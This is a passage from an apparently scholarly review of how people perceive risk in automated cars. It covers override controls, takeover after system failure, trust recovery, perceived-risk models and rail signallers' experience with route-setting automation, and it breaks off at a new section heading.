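People can also change their behaviour without judging the risk at all. Chen and Zhang describe an experiment by Damen in which players of a balloon game took more risks when the balloon responded to their key presses immediately than when it responded after a delay. Damen thought the immediate response gave players a stronger sense of agency, which made the game seem less risky. Karsh and colleagues later found the same increase in risk-taking among players who hadn't noticed the delay or deliberately changed their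 strategy. The immediate response may instead have made pressing the key more rewarding.

It isn't clear that any of this applies to cars. A player who trusts the balloon less can stop early and keep a smaller sum, but a passenger on a motorway has no equally safe way to stop. Some driving studies that Chen and Zhang cite suggest that highly automated assistance has the opposite effect, making people overconfident and more inclined to take risks.

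### Which kind of control matters?

The evidence that people feel safer when they hold the controls is modest. McKenna's participants thought an accident less likely when they were driving, and the Waikato drivers reported somewhat less danger than the passengers. But both results compare driving an ordinary car with being driven by another person. The balloon players took fewer risks when a computer did the pumping, but they may not have felt in more danger. The Dutch road study is the closest test of automation itself, and it found no rise in perceived risk when the system did part of the driving. With 30 drivers, it could easily have missed a small rise.

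Other studies also suggest that people want an override. Survey respondents want to be able to take back control, and Kaszas and Roberts cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people preferred algorithms they could influence to some degree. In focus groups on automated buses, Zoellick (2021) found that participants saw control over the technology as a way to reduce uncertainty and increase trust. This conflicts with Mayer and colleagues' definition, under which trust does not depend on control. Few passengers expect to steer a bus, so the participants may have been thinking of staff or a stop button.

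People may want an override because having one makes a car feel less dangerous, but wanting one doesn't prove that it has this effect. The European survey suggests that an operator's ability to step in can also reassure passengers. Designers may therefore be able to remove the steering wheel without alarming people, as long as passengers believe that someone can still stop the car. No study described here gave people the same automated ride with and without an override and asked how dangerous it felt.

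Feeling able to use a car is different from having control of it, although psychologists call this feeling "perceived behavioural control". *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as people's perceived ability to use an autonomous vehicle, not whether they keep physical control of it. In its survey of 202 people, this perceived ability was associated with the intention to use such vehicles. A passenger could score highly in a car with no wheel or pedals if she knew how to enter a destination and open the doors. The survey therefore can't support the claim that keeping control makes a car feel safer.

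An override probably matters little to a passenger while the car drives well, since she has no reason to use it. Its effect on perceived risk should be easiest to see when the car makes a mistake, by comparing people who can step in with people who can only watch.

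## What happens to perceived risk when the system fails and a person can or cannot step in?

*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which drivers took over from automated cars. Most research of this kind is about how quickly and how well people take over, and much of the rest is about trust. Researchers have seldom asked people how much danger they felt when the car failed, and have even more rarely compared people who could step in with people who could not.

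### What a person can do about a failure

When a car begins to drift towards the barrier on a bend, the kind of car determines what the person inside can do.

| Person | How she learns of the failure | What she can do | What limits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | She may have to notice it herself | Steer or brake | Her attention and the time left |
| Level 3 driver | The car normally asks her to take over | Take over, or let the car try to stop | The car may not accept every input |
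| Passenger in a driverless taxi | She feels the car drift, or gets a message | At most, ask the car to stop | The car chooses when and where |

UN Regulation No. 157 sets international rules for cars that keep their lane automatically at up to 130 kilometres per hour, which is roughly Level 3 automation. In the 2023 version that Karakaya describes, a car that can't continue requests that the driver take over and makes the request more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts to stop by itself, but it can start sooner if the fault is severe. It brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Karakaya calculates that a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour stops about 14 seconds after the request, and one travelling at 130 stops after about 19 seconds.

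The driver can switch the system off during this time, but a light touch on the wheel isn't enough. She has to steer with enough force for long enough, hold the wheel while braking or accelerating, or hold it while the car detects that she is paying attention. The car may also block her input if it would cause an imminent collision. SAE International describes a Level 3 system as switching off as soon as the driver tells it to, which is a little too simple for these cars. A driver who knows the conditions may feel less in control than one who thinks any tug on the wheel will do, even in the same car.

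The taxi passenger's request to stop also takes time to work. If the taxi is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop, and in traffic it may first have to find a suitable place. A stop button could help her if the taxi keeps circling a car park, but it would do little if the taxi suddenly turned into the path of a cyclist. The button might still make her feel safer in both cases.

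### Before the failure

Perceived risk can affect whether a driver wants to step in. In *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 drivers waiting at car maintenance shops in Hefei in 2018. The drivers watched a 28-second video of an automated car, then said how willing they would be to take over a Level 3 car in various situations. Those who perceived more risk had less trust in the safety of automated cars, and those with less trust were more inclined to take over. Perceived risk was related to the intention to take over only indirectly, through trust.

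The drivers were most willing to take over in bad weather (an average of 4.08 on a five-point scale) and least willing when they were in a good mood (2.68). At one point the paper states that a lower score means a stronger intention, but this is probably a slip, because it would mean drivers were keener to take over when they felt cheerful than when it was snowing. The direction of the main result depends on how the researchers coded the scores. They took their questions about risk from a 2009 questionnaire that was probably about ordinary traffic, not automated cars.

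People often step in before anything has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues cite California's 2018 reports on automated car testing, in which about 92 per cent of Uber's 70,165 manual interventions were precautionary. Caution was part of the test drivers' job, but with so many precautionary interventions, a simple count would be a poor measure of failures.

### Does an override reassure people who never use it?

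Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) state in *EMMI* that people trust automation more when they can override it, even if they never do. *EMMI* describes a German research project that plans, among other things, to let people guide a highly automated car indirectly. It presents no experiment. For the general claim that an override raises trust, it cites Kaur and Rampersad on what influences the adoption of driverless cars, and Miller and colleagues on measuring trust through behaviour.

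Oetermann and colleagues base the stronger claim, about people who never use the override, on a single conference paper, Schaefer and Straub's *Will passengers trust driverless vehicles? Removing the steering wheel and pedals* (2016). The subtitle describes the change needed to test the claim. But *EMMI* gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and one seven-page paper is weak support for a claim about users of automation in general. The claim is also about trust, not perceived risk.

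A study could easily find by mistake that an unused override raises trust. Suppose that an override has no influence on trust. Of 100 passengers who have one, 50 rate their trust at 80 out of 100 and don't use it, while the other 50 rate their trust at 40 and do. The passengers who never used the override have an average trust of 80, while an identical group without an override averages 60. The 20-point difference arises because the first average excludes the nervous passengers, who used the override. To avoid this error, researchers can compare everyone who had an override with everyone who did not, or ask about trust before anyone has a reason to use it.

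*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring perceived risk. Fifty people watched simulated cars drive themselves, mostly through a virtual-reality headset, and rated the drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In the last set of drives, participants could use a keyboard to speed up or slow down the car while it still steered itself. They felt significantly safer with this control (p = 0.013). One participant said that being able to control the car when needed made the drive feel safer, and also liked being able to speed up.

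This is direct evidence that a limited means of intervention can make a car feel safer, but the order of the drives weakens it. Participants always got the speed control last, after 18 drives without it, so they may have felt safer partly because they had become used to the simulation. They could also actually make the car safer by slowing it down, so their higher ratings may have been correct. Because they could use the control throughout, the result provides little evidence about whether an unused control makes people feel safer.

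Speed control did not help with every danger. Participants who could control the speed felt less safe with obstacles on the road than without them (p = 0.026). Some pointed out that the car still left the road or hit other road users because they couldn't steer it. Birchler and colleagues conclude that obstacles caused more discomfort when people could interact with the car than when they could not. The tests they report don't establish this, since each compares drives with and without obstacles under only one condition. The comments suggest that people distinguish between dangers they can do something about and those they can't. A stop button might make a passenger feel safer in a car that drives too fast, but not in one that steers badly.

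### At the moment of failure

Karakaya compared two groups of drivers, 56 people in all, in a moving simulator. Their automated car met an obstacle on a motorway and began to stop by itself, once in its own lane and once on the hard shoulder. One group could intervene normally. In the other group, the pedals did nothing, and drivers could change the car's path only by pushing hard against the wheel. Karakaya left the wheel working because drivers might have taken an unresponsive one for a fault.

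Nearly two-thirds of the drivers tried to intervene, on average about 6 seconds after the transition began. Drivers with blocked pedals and drivers with working pedals did not differ significantly in how often they tried.

The interviews and questionnaires suggested that most of the drivers who intervened did so because they wanted to do something different from what the car was doing, so they may have felt quite safe until they took over. They usually tried to overtake the obstacle on the left, and four of them crashed because they hadn't noticed approaching traffic. In an earlier video survey by Karakaya, 49 people had also preferred changing lanes to stopping. Karakaya's experiment measured actual risk by counting collisions and other dangerous events, so it can't show whether the drivers whose pedals didn't work felt more danger than the others.

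*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 24 people supervised a simulated Level 2 car as it overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 kilometres per hour. In each of eight automated drives, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the motorcyclist's path without warning the participant. The participants had no pedals and could prevent the collision only by steering.

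Participants could step in under two arrangements, with four drives in each. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time, so the driver had to keep correcting the automation. Under traded control, the automation let go when the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually took the wheel back once she had stopped applying it for more than a second. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had felt sufficiently in control, felt safe and trusted the car, among other things.

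Drivers reacted faster under shared control and came less close to a collision. But drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Drivers who felt in control may have seen no need to hurry. Avoiding a collision at the last moment may also have left drivers feeling capable, since they gave their ratings afterwards. Either way, a high control rating does not mean the driver had plenty of time.

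The more a driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less she felt that the car understood her. Under shared control, more conflict also went with a stronger feeling of control, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of tests, so it could easily be due to chance. The participants were all between 23 and 36, and after several failures in a row they must have expected the next one.

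George and colleagues made no prediction about how safe drivers would feel. A single rating at the end would combine the near miss with the rest of the roughly 103-second drive. In the written answers, which are more informative, participants said that a lack of safety, resistance in the wheel and a car whose intentions differed from their own weakened their sense of control and responsibility. Feeling unsafe may therefore also make people feel that they have lost control, although researchers usually study the effect in the other direction.

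### After the failure

Most of what is known about the time after a failure concerns trust. Jieun Lee, who rebuilt the milk plant, also used Muir and Moray's questions in a driving simulator. The participants were 56 drivers aged 19 to 75 who had never taken part in a study of automated driving. The simulated Level 2 car steered, changed lanes and kept its speed at or below 80 kilometres per hour. Participants rated their trust and Muir's three bases of trust after the instructions, after a practice drive and after each of four trials.

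In the third trial, every driver had to take over on a bend, 5 seconds after a warning. The failure was either a limitation, with fog appearing just before the warning, or a malfunction, with no visible reason. Half of the drivers in each condition had read detailed instructions that explained the warning and named heavy fog, heavy rain and broken sensors as possible causes. The rest knew only that they might have to take over in certain situations. This gave four groups of 14 drivers.

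| Instructions and type of failure | Average fall in trust after the failure | Average rise after the next, faultless trial |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, limitation | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Detailed, malfunction | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Brief, limitation | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Brief, malfunction | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Trust, rated from 0 to 100, rose sharply after the practice drive and the first trial. The failure then lowered it by an average of about 4 points to 61.5, and the next trial raised it to 67.8. Both changes were small, and only the rise was significant. Neither the instructions nor the type of failure had a significant effect. Drivers who experienced a malfunction trusted the car slightly more at the end than they had beforehand, although Lee had expected a malfunction to cause a lasting loss of trust.

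The two failures may have been too similar to show a difference. In both, the car gave a warning and handed over control on the same kind of bend, so the "malfunction" was much milder than a camera failing without notice. The fog may also have confused drivers, because in the first trial the same car had driven through fog for about a minute without trouble. And since every driver experienced a failure, the study could not measure how much trust would have risen in the fourth trial without one.

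Drivers differed widely, which the averages don't show. Trust fell after the failure in 36 drivers, 32 of whom then regained at least some of it. The other 20 trusted the car more after they had to take over. Perhaps they had been afraid of a failure, and then found that the car warned them and that they could cope. If so, the failure may also have reduced their perceived risk, but Lee did not measure perceived risk. In interviews, several drivers said they would worry about an unexpected failure on a busy city street, which they thought more dangerous than the simulated motorway.

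Of Muir's three bases, dependability was the best single predictor of trust in 11 of the 12 comparisons, one for each level of instruction at each of the six stages. Faith was the best predictor in the remaining comparison, for the group with brief instructions after the practice drive. But the thesis lists the same question for dependability and faith, about how far the driver can count on the automation to do its job. This is probably a printing error, because the faith question in the milk-plant questionnaire was about future situations. If the drivers did see the same question twice, the comparison between the two bases means very little.

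Kraus and colleagues' 2019 study of highly automated driving included people whose car never malfunctioned. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove on a motorway, and they rated their trust from 1 to 7 at intervals. All of them had to take over twice, early in the drive and near the end, when the car reached a design limit. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned halfway through. It signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder without needing the driver's help.

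Trust dipped after the first takeover request and after the malfunction, but recovered both times. By the seventh automatic overtaking manoeuvre, trust no longer differed significantly between participants who had experienced the malfunction and those who had not. After the second takeover request, trust fell in both groups and had not recovered when the experiment ended. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12, almost as much as the malfunction had lowered it in the other group. A planned handover can apparently reduce trust almost as much as a fault, at least for a while. Trust was rated only once more after this drop, so it may have recovered later.

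The second experiment had 47 participants and no takeover requests. Some learned beforehand that reflections could confuse the sensors, and also practised with a malfunction. The others got neither the explanation nor the practice. In the first experiment, everyone had practised with a malfunction but didn't learn its cause.

| Preparation for the malfunction | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust a little later |
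|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only (first experiment) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explanation and practice (second experiment) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The dip was significant in the first two rows but not in the third, and Kraus and colleagues concluded that knowing about malfunctions in advance can prevent a loss of trust. The explanation seems to have mattered more than the practice, because people who had only practised still lost trust. But the two groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 members, and a significant dip in one but not the other doesn't prove that the dips differed.

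The failures in both simulators also ended well. Lee's drivers got a warning, and Kraus and colleagues' car brought itself to a safe stop. Trust would probably recover more slowly after a crash, since Yang and colleagues found that mistakes with consequences reduced trust more. Kraus and colleagues recommended that future studies use more dangerous malfunctions and vary how much control people feel they have.

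Perceived risk need not recover at the same rate as trust. A driver might decide that her car is generally reliable but still tense up on bends like the one where it failed. Or she might trust the car less but feel safer, because she now knows she can catch its mistakes. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) reports a case that may fit the second pattern. A Tesla user had intervened several times after feeling unsafe, but became more comfortable with further driving as the sense of safety changed. This is only one case, and people who were badly frightened by the car may have stopped using it before becoming experienced users.

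### When the passenger can only watch

A driver who successfully takes over when the car fails learns about both the car and her own ability to cope, while a passenger in a driverless taxi learns only about the car. If confidence in their ability to cope reassures drivers after a takeover, passengers should stay uneasy for longer after the same failure. Passengers might also be calmer from the start, because they never had to watch for failures or worry about reacting too late, but neither idea has good evidence behind it.

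The closest case to a passenger who cannot step in when the system fails is a simulated crash studied by Perello-March and colleagues. People who had only watched trusted the car more after the crash than at the start. But a lorry caused the danger in that study, whereas a passenger whose own taxi steers towards a barrier can blame only the taxi.

Studies of passengers more often vary who is driving than what the passenger can do. *In the passenger seat*, for example, compares how safe 50 people felt in a simulator when a human drove and when the car drove itself. Participants sat in the passenger seat for both drives, so the comparison can't show how a stop button would affect their sense of safety. The European survey that Kaszas and Roberts analysed covered a remote operator, but respondents were imagining the ride, and the operator supervised the car whether or not they called for help.

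Researchers could test how each means of intervention affects perceived risk by giving people the same automated ride with a full set of controls, a stop button, a line to a remote operator or nothing at all. But anyone who uses the controls changes the failure. A driver who brakes early may never come near a barrier, so she would be right to rate the danger as low. One solution is to ask for ratings when nobody has yet intervened, once before the failure, when people know only what they could do, and again during a swerve so short that the car corrects it before anyone can react. Any difference between the groups would then have to come from what people believed they could do.

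## Does predictable behaviour lower perceived risk?

A driver who knows that her car drifts on a certain bend can have her hands ready, and a passenger who can't steer can brace herself. Being able to predict what a car will do might therefore make it feel less dangerous, whether or not the person inside can intervene. Figalova, He and colleagues (2023) start from a similar premise in *Perceived Safety and Predictability of Human/AV Interactions*, arguing that people in an automated vehicle must be able to understand and predict it because unexpected behaviour would reduce their acceptance and trust. The idea is plausible but hard to test, partly because "predictable" can mean several things.

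### What "predictable" can mean

Muir used "predictability" to mean consistency. A car is predictable in this sense if it does the same thing whenever the situation is the same, for example if it never brakes for a merging lorry until the lorry is halfway across the lane line.

A car that behaves consistently can still be hard to anticipate. A first-time passenger doesn't know that it tends to brake late, and even its owner may be surprised if its behaviour depends on something she can't see, such as the range of a sensor. A car that announces each manoeuvre is easy to anticipate from the first ride.

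The driver may also be unsure what other road users will do. She can know how her car reacts to merging lorries and still not know whether a particular lorry will merge. Figalova and colleagues connect this uncertainty to the car's own behaviour. The car moves partly according to its predictions of what pedestrians and other drivers will do, so people inside need some idea of those predictions to know what the car will do next.

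### Merging cars on a motorway

The simulator experiment in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* kept the automation consistent and varied the traffic around it. Twenty-five people aged 24 to 76 supervised a Level 2 car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour. They passed 23 slip roads and encountered a dangerous event at 20 of them, meeting each of ten events twice in random order. In nine of the events, another car merged 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead of them and then braked at 2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared. In the tenth, the car ahead braked hard without anyone merging. Participants could brake or accelerate but not steer. After each event, they rated from 0 to 10 how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation.

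They could therefore soon foresee that a slip road meant trouble, but not how close the next car would come. The researchers fitted this equation to the risk ratings:

Perceived risk = 9.38 − 2.47 ln(gap) + 0.20b − 0.038y + 0.47f

The gap is the smallest distance to the car ahead in metres, and b is how hard that car braked. The number of years the participant had held a licence is y, and f is 1 for women and 0 for men. For a man who has held a licence for 20 years, the equation gives these ratings:

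| Smallest gap | Gentle braking (2 m/s²) | Hard braking (8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 metres | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Distance to the car ahead affects perceived risk most. Halving the gap adds 1.7 points, whatever the starting gap. Hard braking adds 1.2 points at the same gap, perhaps because the driver is less sure what will happen in the next second, though hard braking is also more dangerous. Once the researchers had allowed for these factors, it made no difference whether the car ahead had just merged.

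The equation accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, and for 94 per cent of the variation in the average rating of each event. It therefore predicts how a group will rank the events much better than how one person will rate them.

The equation for trust is similar:

Trust = 8.78 − 6.27/TTC − 0.125b + 0.016y + 0.37r

TTC, the time to collision, is the smallest number of seconds in which the cars would have touched if neither had changed speed. The last term, r, is 1 if the participant had met the event before and 0 if not. Trust was therefore about a third of a point higher the second time, but repetition had no significant effect on perceived risk. According to one passage in the paper, participants saw less risk on the second occasion, but the correlation between repetition and perceived risk was only 0.03 and in the opposite direction.

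This result helps separate trust from perceived risk. By the second encounter, participants had seen the automation cope with a car cutting in 5 metres ahead, so they had reason to trust it more, but the gap was still 5 metres. Consistent behaviour apparently improved their opinion of the automated car without making the same event seem less dangerous. The evidence is limited because the second encounter came within the same drive and the automation never failed.

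Trust and perceived risk were otherwise closely linked. Averaged over participants, the two ratings had a correlation of −0.92 across the events. Within individuals it was −0.65, and it was significant for only 13 of the 25 participants. Perceived risk varied widely between events for everybody, but some people's trust hardly changed. Twelve participants rated their trust at 7 or more after every event except the most dangerous one.

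Questionnaire results from before and after the drive were also mixed. General trust in the system rose from 6.8 to 7.9, but participants were no more willing to hand over control than before. They also thought it more necessary to monitor the system, if the scale ran in the direction the question's wording implies.

### How hard would a collision be to avoid?

The regression shows which events felt dangerous but doesn't explain why. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) proposes an explanation based on psychologist Ray Fuller's idea that drivers feel risk as the difficulty of the driving task. In this model, a situation feels more dangerous the harder it would be to avoid a collision.

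The calculation starts with whether the two cars are on a collision course. Pilots know that an aircraft that stays in the same place in the windscreen is on a crossing course with theirs, and that it is getting closer if it also grows larger. The same test works for a car ahead.

The next step is to find every combination of speed and direction that would take the driver's car off the collision course. The difficulty is the smallest change in velocity, by braking, steering or both, needed to reach one of these safe combinations. If the car is already travelling at a safe velocity, the difficulty is zero.

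But drivers may also feel uneasy behind a car that is moving at exactly their own speed, since it could brake at any moment. The model therefore replaces each car's real velocity with a perceived one:

v′ = v + at + u

Here v is the real velocity, a is the acceleration, and t is a short time over which the driver projects that acceleration. The last term, u, is an imaginary velocity that stands for uncertainty. It represents the chance of a sudden manoeuvre for the other car, and imprecise steering and speed control for the driver's own car. The model counts only errors that bring the cars together, and uses their average size. This average grows as a car's speed becomes less certain.

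Finally, the model allows for severity by giving more weight to higher speeds:

R = |g| × (v/v₀)^α

R is perceived risk, and |g| is the size of the smallest velocity change that would avoid a collision, calculated from the perceived velocities. In the second factor, v is the driver's actual speed, v₀ is a reference speed such as the speed limit, and α sets how much speed matters.

Suppose that a driver is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), 20 metres behind a car moving at the same speed. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide. She allows 1 metre per second for imprecise control of her own car. If the car ahead has held its speed for miles, she allows 1 metre per second for that as well, but if it keeps surging and slowing, she allows 4. With v₀ at 27.8 metres per second and α at 0.52, the values that He and colleagues used for the merging events, the results are:

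| | Steady car ahead | Erratic car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference in speed | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Perceived speed of her own car | 26 m/s | 26 m/s |
| Perceived speed of the car ahead | 24 m/s | 21 m/s |
| Time until they seem likely to touch | 10 s | 4 s |
| Sideways speed needed to move 1.8 m in that time | 0.18 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Perceived risk, after the weight for speed (0.95) | 0.17 | 0.43 |

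The gap and the real speeds are identical, but the erratic car feels two and a half times as risky. If the driver could only brake, she would need to slow by 5 metres per second for the erratic car and 2 for the other, the same ratio. The scores have no natural unit, so He and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 10 before comparing them with people's ratings.

### Does uncertainty really make a gap feel riskier?

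He and colleagues tested the model on the merging events and on an earlier experiment in which obstacles suddenly appeared ahead of people driving manually. With the uncertainty terms, the model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in average ratings in both. Without them, it accounted for 58 per cent in the merging events and 81 per cent with the obstacles.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't prove that drivers felt uncertain. The researchers didn't ask drivers what they expected the other car to do, or vary how predictable the cars were. They set the size of the uncertainty to the value that best fitted the ratings, and used the same value for every merging car. This term makes any close car seem dangerous, even at a matching speed, so it could equally represent a dislike of being close. A much simpler formula, based only on the gap and the other car's braking, also reached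 90 per cent in the merging events.

The simple formula did badly with the obstacles because it ignores anything to the side. The collision avoidance model also transferred well. With parameters from the merging events, it still accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the obstacle ratings, and with parameters from the obstacle events, it accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the merging ratings. This is good evidence that difficulty of avoidance captures something general about perceived risk. However, He and colleagues in one place describe the obstacle ratings as ratings of the steering effort required, which a model of avoidance difficulty ought to predict well.

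The severity term is almost untested. Speeds barely varied in the merging events, and the researchers set α to zero for the obstacles, which removes the term.

A larger dataset was less favourable to the collision avoidance model. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* used 2,164 people's ratings of video clips from 105 motorway events to estimate how perceived risk changed over time. On events it had not been fitted to, the collision avoidance model had a typical error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.51 for a neural network. The network is far more flexible, so it can fit patterns that no simple theory describes.

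The thesis *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) analysed which information such networks used and concluded that distance to other road users and uncertainty about their behaviour both shape perceived risk. But in the video study, the measure of uncertainty again came from the collision avoidance model, not the viewers. A more direct test would be to show people the same gap at the same speeds and tell only some of them that the lorry ahead belongs to a convoy that always holds its speed.

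### Driving style and expectation

The driver's risk field is another model of perceived risk. It assigns a height to each point in an area ahead of the car, representing how strongly the driver believes her car might end up there. The model multiplies each height by a penalty for being at that point and adds up the results. In *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) tested the model with penalties of 0 for the driver's own lane, 250 for the oncoming lane, 500 for ground beside the road and 5,000 for a parked van.

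The field reaches as far as the car will travel in three seconds, and its height falls towards the far end:

height = 0.04 × (s − 3v)²

Here s is the distance ahead in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. A kerb in the car's path 15 metres ahead counts nine times as much at 20 metres per second as at 10. The field also widens with distance and with steering, because a driver is less sure where her car will go on a sharp bend. The field therefore covers uncertainty about her own path, but not about other people's intentions.

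Kolekar and colleagues tried the model on a Nissan test track in Japan. Eight professional test drivers drove five laps by hand and, on another day, rode twelve laps in an automated Nissan Leaf, ready to take over. They thought aloud as the car drove. The researchers divided the track into 12 sectors and marked a sector as risky if the driver said something like "close to the curb", cried out in alarm or took over.

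The share of risky sectors rose with the model's estimate. A smooth curve fitted the average shares with an r² of 0.98 on bends and 0.59 at a van parked just outside the lane. Before fitting the curve for bends, the researchers grouped 855 passes into 14 levels of estimated risk. This averaged out most of the differences between drivers and laps, so the 0.98 does not mean that the model can predict 98 per cent of what a driver says. The drivers gave no risk ratings, so neither figure is a correlation with ratings.

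The sharpest bend on the track had a low risk estimate because the car slowed down for it. The estimate was high on a gentler bend where the car ran close to the kerb, and several drivers complained about the kerb. A car's speed and position on a bend can apparently affect perceived risk more than the bend's sharpness does.

Drivers may compare the car with what they would do themselves. When driving by hand, they slowed down earlier than the model predicted. A car that brakes when the model predicts may therefore alarm its driver even if it always takes the bend safely, because it is still going at full speed at the point where she would have braked. She can't yet tell whether it will brake later or has failed to detect the bend.

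The model estimated low risk at the two intersections because the road there was a wide area of empty tarmac. Even when the estimate was at its lowest level, five of the eight drivers made a worried comment or took over at these intersections. Kolekar and colleagues point out that people slow down at intersections because they expect traffic, even if none is in sight. A model that includes only what is physically present will miss that kind of danger.

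The researchers had planned to test driving style directly by comparing six ways of driving the track, including an exact replay of a human's lap, the same lap at 90 per cent of the speed, and a lap that followed the middle of the lane. They dropped the comparison because the test car couldn't reproduce these laps accurately enough. It remains uncertain whether drivers would feel safest with the most human style or just the slowest.

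### Signallers who can't see the next move

Rail signallers have worked alongside automation for much longer than most drivers. A field study in four British signalling centres covered 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. The system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and prioritises trains when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects a poor decision can set the route herself before the system does, or switch off the automation on one stretch of track.

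Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening, and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The signallers then filled in a questionnaire about the system.

Because workstations differ, the researchers compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation and grouped them by how much they had intervened. The five who intervened most were more likely than the eight who intervened least to agree that the system was "very unpredictable, I never know what it is going to do". They also trusted it less and felt they understood it less well.

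The questionnaire has separate items for consistency and for how easily signallers could foresee the system's next move. Signallers who intervened a lot did not differ significantly from the others on whether the system was very consistent or would always make the same decision in the same circumstances. This suggests that a machine can be consistent in Muir's sense while its operator still finds its next move hard to foresee. But the two groups also gave similar answers about whether they could predict the system "from moment to moment", and those answers should have differed if foreseeing the next move is what matters.

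With groups this small, the study could easily miss a real difference, and some of the differences it found may be due to chance. The researchers found nine significant differences in 57 comparisons between individual answers, when about three would be expected even if the groups were identical. It is also unclear whether signallers intervene because they can't predict the system, or never learn to predict it because they intervene before it has shown what it would do.

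The study provides rare evidence about trust and intervention in real work, but not about perceived risk. The signallers aimed to minimise delays, so a signaller who stepped in early may have been worried about a late train rather than an accident.

### After ten minutes in an automated car

Pascale, Rodwell and colleagues (2021) measured perceived risk in *Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle*. Sixty people from South-East Queensland, aged 21 to 82, rode for ten minutes as passengers in a Level 3 car on public roads with ordinary traffic. Before and after the ride, they rated the risk of manoeuvres such as turning, accelerating and braking for an intersection. After the ride, they rated the manoeuvres as significantly less risky and were more willing to accept such vehicles.

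The more often the car detected hazards that weren't there, the more perceived risk fell. This doesn't fit well with the obvious interpretation of the fall, that passengers had learned what to expect. If the car braked or hesitated for these imaginary hazards, it must have been harder to predict. Passengers may have taken the false alarms as a sign of caution, and felt reassured that the car would also notice a real hazard. A car's behaviour can perhaps surprise passengers without frightening them, as long as it errs on the side of caution.

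People also gave their first ratings when they could only imagine the ride. Someone who pictures a car lurching through traffic will give a lower rating after almost any uneventful trip. With no comparison group, such as people who rode the same route with a human driver, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the automation. A ten-minute ride also provides very little evidence about actual risk. A car that crashed once every 1,000 hours would have a terrible record, but it would complete 99.98 per cent of ten-minute rides without a crash.

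### Is it prediction or habit?

Familiarity could lower perceived risk in several ways. A passenger may learn to foresee the car's manoeuvres, so that a sharp turn no longer surprises her. She may learn only that the turns end well, even though each one still surprises her. Even without any knowledge of the car, she may become habituated, which means that her reaction fades with repetition, as it does to the noise of a nearby railway line.

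The merging experiment offers some evidence against rapid habituation, since the second encounter with an event felt no less dangerous than the first. Pupil dilation provides further, though weak, evidence. It did not differ significantly between events in the first encounters, but it did in the second. Perhaps participants were tense at every slip road at first, and later reacted more to some events than to others. That would be learning, whereas habituation should have weakened all their reactions.

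Longer driving experience could lower perceived risk. In the merging experiment, drivers rated the risk of the same event 0.038 points lower for each extra year they had held a licence, or about three-quarters of a point lower for 20 extra years. Experienced drivers may be better at predicting what a merging car will do, more confident that they could step in, or just used to close calls. Previous experience of adaptive cruise control or lane centering had no significant correlation with perceived risk, but only nine of the 25 participants had any.

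Asking passengers to predict the car's behaviour would help separate these explanations. A researcher could stop a video just before each manoeuvre and ask them what the car would do next. Those who had learned to predict it would answer correctly. If perceived risk fell just as much among passengers who kept guessing wrong, prediction could not be the reason.

### When a car is predictably bad

A car can be both predictable and dangerous, like the pump that overfills its tank every morning. The automation in the merging experiment is a mild example. It didn't react to a merging car until the car's centre had crossed the lane line, which the researchers considered typical of systems on the market. A driver who has learned that her car always responds late will be less surprised, but she has no reason to think the gap is any safer.

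In the collision avoidance model, uncertainty is only one source of perceived risk, so certainty lowers perceived risk only when what a person expects is less dangerous than what she had feared. In the earlier example, the erratic car 20 metres ahead scored 0.43. If the driver is instead certain that the car ahead is doing 15 metres per second while she is doing 25, the score rises to 0.94, because the cars seem likely to touch in 1.8 seconds.

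Certainty can also help by giving a person time to act. The signallers all agreed their system performed well in normal running, and most thought it performed badly during disruption. They knew roughly when to expect poor performance. They seldom switched the system off completely, and instead took over the decisions they expected it to get wrong.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such option. If she knows that the taxi always brakes late at a certain junction, she may be less startled when it does, but she may also start to worry before it gets there.

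## Does showing or explaining what the system does lower perceived risk?

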